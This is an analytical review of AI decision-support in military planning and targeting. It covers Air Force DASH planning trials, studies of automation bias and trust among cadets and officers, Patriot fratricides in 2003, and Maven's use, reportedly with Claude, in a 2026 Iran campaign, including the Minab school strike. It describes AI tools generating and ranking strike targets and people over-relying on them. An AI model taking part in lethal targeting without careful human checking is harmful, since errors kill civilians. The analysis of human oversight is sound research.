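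About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. It is encouraging that the repair was simple, but a single fault spoiled about a fifth of the tool's recommendations, and the crews had to work with the faulty version during the trial.

### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

DASH 3 required complete courses of action. Some problems were familiar to Air Force crews, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were less familiar, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

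Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, and that the software could generate them in under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met the same standard.

The 97% is the best tool's score, not the average. Part of it may be luck, as with the top-scoring plan in a simulator. If seven tools were all 85% reliable and each produced 33 plans, the highest score would average about 93%. That 8-point advantage is too small to explain the 49-point gap between the best tool and the crews, so the tool very probably did outperform them at this task. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, which may be much lower.

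The number of plans matters less here than how they were related. If the plans were independent, even 32 sound plans out of 33 would give a 95% confidence interval that lies above 84% for the best tool's true rate of sound plans. But several plans for the same airstrike may all depend on one correct fuel calculation.

### What a viable plan is

A plan counted as viable if it could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks. This useful minimum does not distinguish a workable plan that would probably lose one aircraft from one that would probably lose five. The TigerClaw experiments measured each side's losses after a simulated battle, but the Air Force has reported nothing similar for DASH.

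A commander needs only one good plan, so a 48% score does not mean that crews would have failed half the time. If a crew offered three options and each had an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one would be viable 86% of the time. The figure would be lower if a crew repeated the same mistake in all three, for example by misremembering a missile's range. The commander would also have to recognise the good option.

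The DASH 3 figures also compare software with people, although the trials are meant to improve how the two work together. Crews might have corrected most of the best tool's remaining errors, or they might have rejected some of its sound plans. A score for the plans crews finally chose with the software's help would show which happened.

### Prepared data and unprepared people

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's general aims to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including each one's chance of defeating a given target. The people often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best software retained them all.

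The company behind the 97% score had first done extensive work to prepare the briefing for the software. It had "normalized all the data", or put it into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. The time of under a minute excludes this work. If preparation took 40 hours and the software then saved 18 minutes per plan, it would have to produce 133 plans before it saved any time overall. Commanders might still gladly accept this, because time is usually far more valuable during a battle than before it. The preparation is harder to justify if the data change every day and somebody has to prepare them again.

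The crews were working outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems that spanned several domains, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally use classified networks with real performance data, but in the trial they had to use unclassified approximations.

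All this makes 48% a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do familiar work. It may be a fairer estimate of how well an air crew plans when it suddenly has to use ships, satellites and cyber forces. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop after DASH 2 that operators like Mucheberger lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that the trial had prompted ideas about using satellites where a crewed aircraft would be at risk. Software that has every service's weapons in its tables could especially help an air crew in that position.

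Some of that help might not require AI. Crews with a clean, searchable version of the briefing might have forgotten less and produced more viable plans, just as better use of data seems to explain much of the gain in forecasting A-10 spare parts. DASH 3 did not separate the benefit of the planning software from that of well-organised data.

### Weather and hallucinations

Claude's example from DASH 2 involved weather, which DASH 3 could not test fully because the simulation did not fully include it. Staff added weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was delayed. Software can use the fact that an airfield is closed directly, but it needs an extra step to work out that a layer of cloud will make one weapon ineffective but not another. That step was missing in DASH 2. The 97% score therefore does not show that the companies had solved the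 problem.

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit hosting the trials, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the crew has to discuss and work around weather, which may be difficult to write code for. Leaving weather to the crew is reasonable as long as they know which factors the software has ignored.

Ohlund also said that the team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, during DASH 3. Giving the software a fixed set of checked data probably helped by leaving fewer gaps to fill with guesses. But this result is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs people checked and how closely. Whatever the cause, even the best tool produced some plans that were not viable.

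### How the crews came to trust the software

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a US participant in DASH 3, was sceptical at first because building a course of action is difficult and nuanced. Nguyen later called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and said that having them to build on increased Nguyen's trust. Henley reports a similar change among other operators as they gained experience.

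The best tool's score probably justified greater trust in it. An "80% solution" is a different measure, because it describes a mostly finished plan in which the crew still has to find what is wrong or missing. If the flaw is a tanker that arrives an hour late, the rest of the plan may be useless.

In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. Reasons help if they reveal a mistake, but a tool that has ignored the cloud can still accurately describe a weapon's range and accuracy, which might make a bad choice look better. The Air Force does not appear to have published how many unsound plans the crews accepted or how many sound ones they rejected. Its researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so they may already know part of the answer. The published remarks come from a few participants in official releases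 and arranged interviews, and they cannot rule out automation bias.

### Linking the tools in 2026

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can execute. The May 2026 trial, MASH, began to connect these steps. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. Each simulation used tools from three teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data among them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

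The results again concerned speed. Captain Adam Sochia said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a task a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said analysis was continuing, but early trends resembled the previous gains in speed.

The Air Force has not published viability scores for MASH, although such scores matter more when tools are linked. If three tools were each right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right 91% of the time. With 13 such steps, all would be right 67% of the time. Having people check the results between steps could raise that rate, but it would use up some of the time the software saved.

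The organisers gave every company's software the same user interface, which made the tools easier to use. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes this as a key to the trial's speed. The shared interface may also make it harder for crews to calibrate their trust, because a crew that has learned to rely on an excellent tool could trust a weaker one just as much if it looks the same. Showing each tool's past record beside its recommendation would help.

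The number and quality of plans rose in the second week, after programmers had responded to the crews' comments. Such quick fixes are a strength of this approach, but they depended on programmers sitting directly behind the operators, which would be difficult in a headquarters that has to keep moving to avoid attack.

A member of the Space Force led the crew in the July 2026 trial. Laboratory software measured the runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, so operators and programmers could see the effect immediately. The organisers changed the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire, during the battle. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures, so the public cannot tell how well the tools performed after the change.

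### What the trials mean for brittleness

DASH weakens the claim that software needs a large record of past wars before it can help plan a battle. The teams built useful tools in a week or two, and the best one in DASH 3 worked from a short briefing. The tools probably took more than two weeks of work in total, since the Air Force wanted to know whether companies could supply existing commercial products, but none of that work required thousands of examples of real multi-domain battles.

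The trials also weaken the argument by Whitty and Probasco's team that people adapt to unfamiliar problems more easily than software. In DASH 3, people and software worked on the same unfamiliar problems, and the best software did much better. This is good evidence about problems whose facts are all in the briefing, but in a war, planners also have to decide which facts to believe.

Missing or wrong data would test that ability. Suppose a briefing gives a missile an 80% chance of destroying a target when its true chance is 40%. Two independent shots would appear to have a 96% chance of success but would really have 64%, and a plan based on them could still be viable by the scorers' standard. People relying on the same briefing would make the same mistake, although an experienced officer might remember that the missile had performed badly before.

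The effect of enemy jamming on the tools also remains largely untested. The DASH 3 problems included managing the electromagnetic spectrum, and the briefing listed jammers, but planning how to use jammers is different from planning while an enemy jams the links that supply the software with data. The Air Force does not appear to have reported a run in which the tools lost part of their data halfway through, so nobody outside the programme knows whether the tools' plans would get slightly worse or fail completely.

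The changing rules of engagement in July made conditions somewhat less stable, but organisers can tell everyone when a rule has changed, while an enemy would try to hide a change of tactics. The commentary in War on the Rocks warns that an opponent could use decoy formations and false signals to mislead a headquarters without tampering with its software. The software could then produce, within seconds, a viable plan to attack forces that were not there.

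None of the published results shows how well the software's plans work against an opponent who adapts to them. The July trial focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and Ohlund said future trials would continue this work.

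## Studies of trust among officers and operators

The Air Force has not published how often DASH crews accepted bad plans or rejected good ones. Other researchers have counted such errors, but mostly among civilians and trainee officers, and mostly on simple tasks such as identifying an aircraft. Senior officers have also rated how much they would trust various AI systems.

### Why more trust is not always better

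A person can accept or reject a machine's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong. That gives four outcomes:

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgment even when the machine's is better. Training that only makes officers more willing to follow a system will reduce algorithm aversion but increase automation bias.

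Both errors can kill. The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but under extreme stress, the crew rejected that identification. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, resulted partly from a mistake by an automated aid.

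Calibrated trust has to vary from case to case, so that an officer rejects mainly the wrong recommendations. Matching trust to a system's average reliability is not enough. Suppose 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. An officer who accepts all 100 makes 20 errors. One who accepts 80 at random will, on average, accept 16 wrong recommendations and reject 16 right ones, for a total of 32 errors.

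Whether an officer should accept a system's advice also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. If attacking a wrong target is nine times as harmful as missing a right one, the officer should accept the advice only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A supply officer whose two possible errors are about equally harmful could accept advice that is more than 50% likely to be right.

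### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

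In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the opinion was right. They also varied whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts strike a better balance.

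But many participants had good reason to change their answers when advised to. On average, they identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, which is little better than guessing. Few had expert knowledge of AI, either, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

Another result is better evidence that a background in AI helps. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased, though people with more background may have differed in other ways that explain the improvement.

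### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of their answers and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it.

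Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias in military personnel. This is plausible, since all West Point cadets learn about working with AI, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The civilians came from nine countries, not just the United States, and had taken the test three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part. The cadets were students in their early twenties, so the result may not apply to experienced commanders.

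The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But these figures seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues count 516 rounds for cadets, close to the total of about 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of every nine rounds). If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice.

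The number of rejections also points to this problem. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and the study counts 229 of these as rejections. Cadets are unlikely to have been wrong at first in nearly nine out of ten of these rounds, because they had correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft. The finding on automation bias does not have this weakness, since it is based only on people who changed their answers.

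The study also shows why researchers need to measure reliance as well as stated trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated trust in AI was 0.61 among cadets and 0.59 among civilians, yet the cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following it. Answers to more specific questions came closer to predicting behaviour. Among civilians, the share who agreed that AI is more accurate than people exceeded the share who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets the share who disagreed was larger by 7 points.

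### What senior officers say they would trust

Research on serving officers has relied more on their stated opinions. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services choose their generals and admirals. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a sample of nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings. He did not choose them to be representative of either service.

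Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a strong opponent and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. A computer randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the rating on average.

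Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. These were some of the main effects:

| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
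| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

On the original five-point scale, the effect of civilian deaths was about 1.2 points and the effect of precision was about 0.4. Whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did whether China or Russia also had it.

The officers evidently did not trust AI unconditionally, but the ratings do not show whether they would notice a bad recommendation. The descriptions also stated the technology's precision and the resulting deaths, facts that commanders often learn only afterwards, if at all. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems with no accountable human, but when targets are rare, even a detector that does well in tests can produce mostly false alarms.

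Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, but the descriptions covered technologies for tasks such as strikes, intelligence collection and relaying communications. An officer might judge software that drafts a campaign plan differently.

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate ones, especially when the technologies contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point result because the two studies measured different things, and a cadet can be willing to use an imperfect system and still check its answers.

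### Trainees who ignored the labels

An Australian experiment came closer to an operator's job. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. An unknown person appeared in each clip, and the trainee could fire by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed firing only after positive identification of hostile intent.

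The person carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or a phone in others. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision.

The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. Every trainee received the warning, so the experiment cannot show how much it mattered. The sample was also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

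The trainees made many mistakes. If Dobos and colleagues used a standard logistic model, their estimates for the higher-resolution clips in one scene imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29% when the person had a camera. A correct "camera" label might have prevented many of these errors if trainees had used it. But by ignoring the labels, they also avoided being misled by incorrect ones.

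The clips lasted only seconds, and trainees could see the person for themselves. Staff who use a fused picture of a distant battle often can't check it by eye, so they may depend much more on the software.

### Obvious failures and polished mistakes

Defence researchers often argue that brittle systems will lose commanders' trust, and some evidence supports this. The War College officers preferred precise systems, and Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2014 study which found that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. But none of these experiments gave officers a system that worked well for weeks and then failed when conditions changed. Lushenko described each technology as having a fixed level of precision, and so could not test brittleness.

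Others worry that officers will defer too readily. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly argues that in military planning, people watch a system less closely the more reliable it is, and that their own skills may fade while they rely on it. Pfaff offers no new measurements, but the argument is plausible, and Lyell and Coiera's review supports part of it.

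A brittle system could lead to both too much trust and too little. A recogniser might get 196 of its first 200 cases right, then only 12 of the next 20 after the enemy changes its camouflage. Its overall accuracy would still be almost 95%, so an officer who relied on that figure would trust it far too much. Another officer, shaken by the eight recent errors, may stop using it even for vehicles it still recognises well. Displaying recent results separately for each type of target would help both officers, provided somebody can find out which answers were right.

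Trust also depends on how obvious the errors are. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. Suppose a planning tool makes ten serious errors in 100 plans. Three are obvious, such as a convoy route through a lake, and the other seven are mistaken assumptions about the enemy in well-written plans. Staff who notice only the obvious ones will put the error rate at 3% instead of 10%. They may also come to distrust the tool's routes, which are usually sound, while accepting its mistaken assumptions about the enemy.

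The aircraft experiments could not test this, because the advice was only "friendly" or "enemy". A better test would be to give officers the same flawed plan as rough notes and as a finished staff document, and count how many accept each version.

Pfaff raises the more basic difficulty that a plan's outcome does not show whether the plan was good. For many plans, nobody can say which row of the two-by-two table the advice belongs in. Pfaff suggests judging whether the people and software together present relevant information clearly, reach plausible explanations and revise them as events unfold. These criteria are sensible but harder to score than right and wrong answers. Most plans contain parts that staff can check, such as fuel, range and weather, so researchers can still measure trust in those.

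### Test records, confidence and explanations

One possible remedy is to tell users how thoroughly a system has been tested. Kahn and colleagues tried this with military cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. In the matching civilian group, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

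Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets were right to pay attention to testing, but they could not check the claims about it, and in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. If a supplier exaggerates its tests, or the tests took place in a different war, trusting such claims could lead officers to accept wrong advice.

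A confidence figure for each answer would be more useful than a general test record, because officers could concentrate on the doubtful cases. None of these experiments with trainees tested such a figure, which would have to stay accurate as conditions changed.

Explanations are a popular proposal for building trust. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, argued that explanations would give coalition partners justified confidence in one another's systems. The argument makes sense for forces that share software they did not build, but they did not test it with military users. In DASH 2, explanations from the software did make battle managers more confident.

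Drawing on research into automation bias, Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A simple explanation may leave out the weak point in the advice, and a tired officer may take the advice on faith if the explanation is difficult. Explanations are most useful when they give the officer something to check. An officer told that an object is a launcher because of its shape may simply agree, but one told that the identification depends on the 06:00 image being from today can check the image's date.

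### Independent judgment and practice with failures

Another remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Both aircraft experiments had every participant answer first, so they cannot measure the effect of doing so. A proper test would show half the participants the advice before they answer.

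The remedy would also take time in a headquarters, where officers who had to write a complete plan before seeing the software's would lose most of the speed they wanted from it. In a quicker version, they would write down the three facts most likely to ruin a plan, such as cloud over the target, and then check the software's plan against those facts.

Practice with a system's failures is promising but largely untested on military users. Participants in the aircraft experiments practised identifying aircraft but did not practise spotting the adviser's mistakes. Instructors could plant errors in exercises, tell officers afterwards which ones they missed, and use new errors in the next exercise. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some reason to expect this to keep people alert. But if the planted errors are all of one kind, officers may learn to find only that kind.

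A short introduction to AI might lead officers to rely on it too much. In the nine-country survey, the estimated rate of changing answers on an AI's advice was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. The survey compared different people at a single point in time, so it does not prove that a short course would have this effect, but trainers have reason to test officers before and after a course.

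Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeyed such a procedure would accept wrong advice even without any personal bias toward machines, and better training would not prevent this.

Commanders already use briefings to check whether human subordinates have understood them. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and back briefings, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out. Software could do something similar by listing the commander's limits beside the parts of the plan that meet them. A language model might restate an order perfectly and still produce a plan that violates it, so officers would have to check the plan itself.

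Madison and McDowell's team worry that commanders may end up supervising AI outputs they do not understand and cannot properly change. Asking officers for their own judgment before they see the AI's output could help prevent this, but only if they have the time and authority to act on that judgment.

### Teaching the machine and learning from it

Some researchers want officers to correct a system instead of just accepting or rejecting its advice. Preece and Cerutti call one version of this "tellability", meaning that a user can give the machine facts it lacks. A soldier who knows that a street is always empty on market day could tell the software before it flags the quiet as a warning. This would also help with the shortage of data, since one sentence from someone who knows the area may be as useful as many unlabelled images.

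*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that learn from people's instructions, demonstrations, corrections and ratings. For example, an officer might move a proposed route or rank three plans. Human feedback improved COA-GPT's plans in TigerClaw, but that experiment did not measure whether the person giving the feedback became better at spotting the model's errors.

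A machine learning system in a headquarters also has many people to learn from. Madison, Novoseller and their co-authors point out that most existing methods learn from one person, or treat several people's feedback as if it came from one. If a logistics officer rejects a plan because it needs too much fuel and an operations officer approves it because it is fast, averaging their ratings would hide why they disagree. The researchers suggest giving more weight to feedback from people with relevant expertise, but this is still a research proposal.

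Co-learning means that people and models adapt to each other. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planning team of one person and one AI system. The team had an hour to judge whether the likely civilian harm from a cyberattack on a city's air defences was proportionate to the military advantage. In one of the model's equations, the AI's authority changes at this rate:

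rate of change in authority = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

T is the person's trust, S is how well the person and the AI share an understanding of the situation, and σ is uncertainty in the environment. The k values are the weights on these three variables. Maathuis and Cools started with T at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35, and set the k values at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The trust term is then 0.18, and the other two terms cancel out at 0.0875 each, so the AI's authority begins to rise.

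For the first 30 simulated minutes, the person and the AI both learned, and trust grew. Trust then collapsed under high uncertainty, faster than the oversight rules could gradually reduce the AI's authority, so the AI lost that authority abruptly. In a real headquarters, staff might have to take over a half-finished plan when uncertainty is high. But no officers took part, and the researchers chose the numbers, so the simulation shows only what follows from their assumptions.

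Evidence from real teams is mixed. Maathuis and Cools cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of a robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Lushenko cites 2024 research by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone.

Co-learning also makes trust harder to calibrate, because the system keeps changing. An officer who has learned where one version fails may look for the wrong errors in the next. A newly arrived officer may inherit a model that has adapted to a predecessor's habits and mistakes.

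## Reports from systems in operational use

In operational use, people often learn that a system was wrong only after an inquiry, if at all. An early example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot combines radars with missile launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Engineers wrote the rules that the 2003 version's software used to distinguish aircraft from missiles by features such as speed and flight path; the software did not learn them from data.

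On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the software had misclassified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered types used worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery received no identification signal from the jet and lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the air traffic. Its crew, who had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

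Ten days later, Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If one flight in 10,000 had looked like a missile, there would have been about four false alarms for nine real targets. The board also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned in training to trust the software. It recommended giving crews more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

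Systems built on written rules can also be brittle, but when they fail, engineers can find the rule that is too broad and tighten it. A neural network has no such rule to edit, so engineers usually have to collect new examples and retrain it.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting, and the data company Palantir is its lead contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a map-based program that combines drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and people review the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the forces that could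 attack it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. The language model in Maven at the start of the 2026 war with Iran was Anthropic's Claude.

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) first disclosed that US forces were using Claude in the attack on Iran, and two sources confirmed it for CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Accounts of what Claude did differ. Sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger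 of future AI-powered warfare*. A War on the Rocks commentary says they generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls one press description of Claude's role inaccurate. Without an official account, outsiders can't tell whether Claude proposed targets itself or mainly sorted and summarised what other software had found.

The Pentagon later ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude after a contract dispute, and Anthropic sued. A replacement model would make different mistakes, so what operators had learned about Claude's mistakes would only partly apply.

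### How fast the campaign moved

The war began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A White House accounting on 8 April put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 targets a day. General Caine gave the same total and said that more than 4,000 were "dynamic" targets, which emerged during the fighting, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*. The Air Force chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, repeated the total in September, according to Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The officials counted targets, although some accounts call them strikes, and one target may need several strikes.

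It is hard to say how much of this pace came from AI. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven, while War on the Rocks puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software, because the number of targets struck also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles and on planning time. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that it fell partly because forces had worked through their original list. New targets took time to identify, validate and plan for.

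Exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence of Maven's effect on speed. In them, the XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, commanders could have the same staff analyse about 33 times as many targets in the same time, spend 33 times as long checking each one, or do some of both.

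RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut work that had taken hours or even days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Human decisions are a weaker safeguard if the people making them also have only seconds.

### How accurate Maven was

The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations by the XVIII Airborne Corps, it correctly identified objects 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions, Military Times reports. Such conditions would probably reduce the analysts' accuracy too, but a drop of at least half is still evidence of brittleness.

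Identifying an object in an image is only one step in targeting, so these scores do not mean that 40% of the strikes on Iran hit the wrong thing. Analysts check the labels, and fixed sites may come from existing intelligence files instead. Maven's models may also have improved a great deal since 2024. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in the war.

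CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous. CSIS bases this claim on the program's features, such as quick review of AI labels, and gives no wartime error rates. The evidence that Maven saves time is strong, but almost no public evidence shows how often the resulting decisions were right.

### The school at Minab

In the campaign's worst known error, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US intelligence had listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

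The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Forecast International reports that the New York Times found a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* recounts that a US analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Nobody had corrected the main database by the time the war began.

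The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what officials told Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders took part in the reviews, and confidence that the Minab site was military stayed high throughout. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the site.

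Reviewers who all rely on the same evidence add little protection, just like sensors with shared blind spots. If each of five reviewers independently had a 50% chance of noticing a wrong target, only about 3% of wrong targets would get past all five. But all five would miss a wrong target if they trusted the same incorrect database entry.

Maven played a limited but important part in the error. It helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some Central Command personnel relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that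 there was no evidence its software was to blame.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error for a strike on a school in Iran, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, The Decoder reports.

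These explanations are compatible. People failed to correct the database and approved the target, but some of them apparently believed that the software was running a check that it did not run. Some staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The aircraft experiments did not test this kind of miscalibrated trust.

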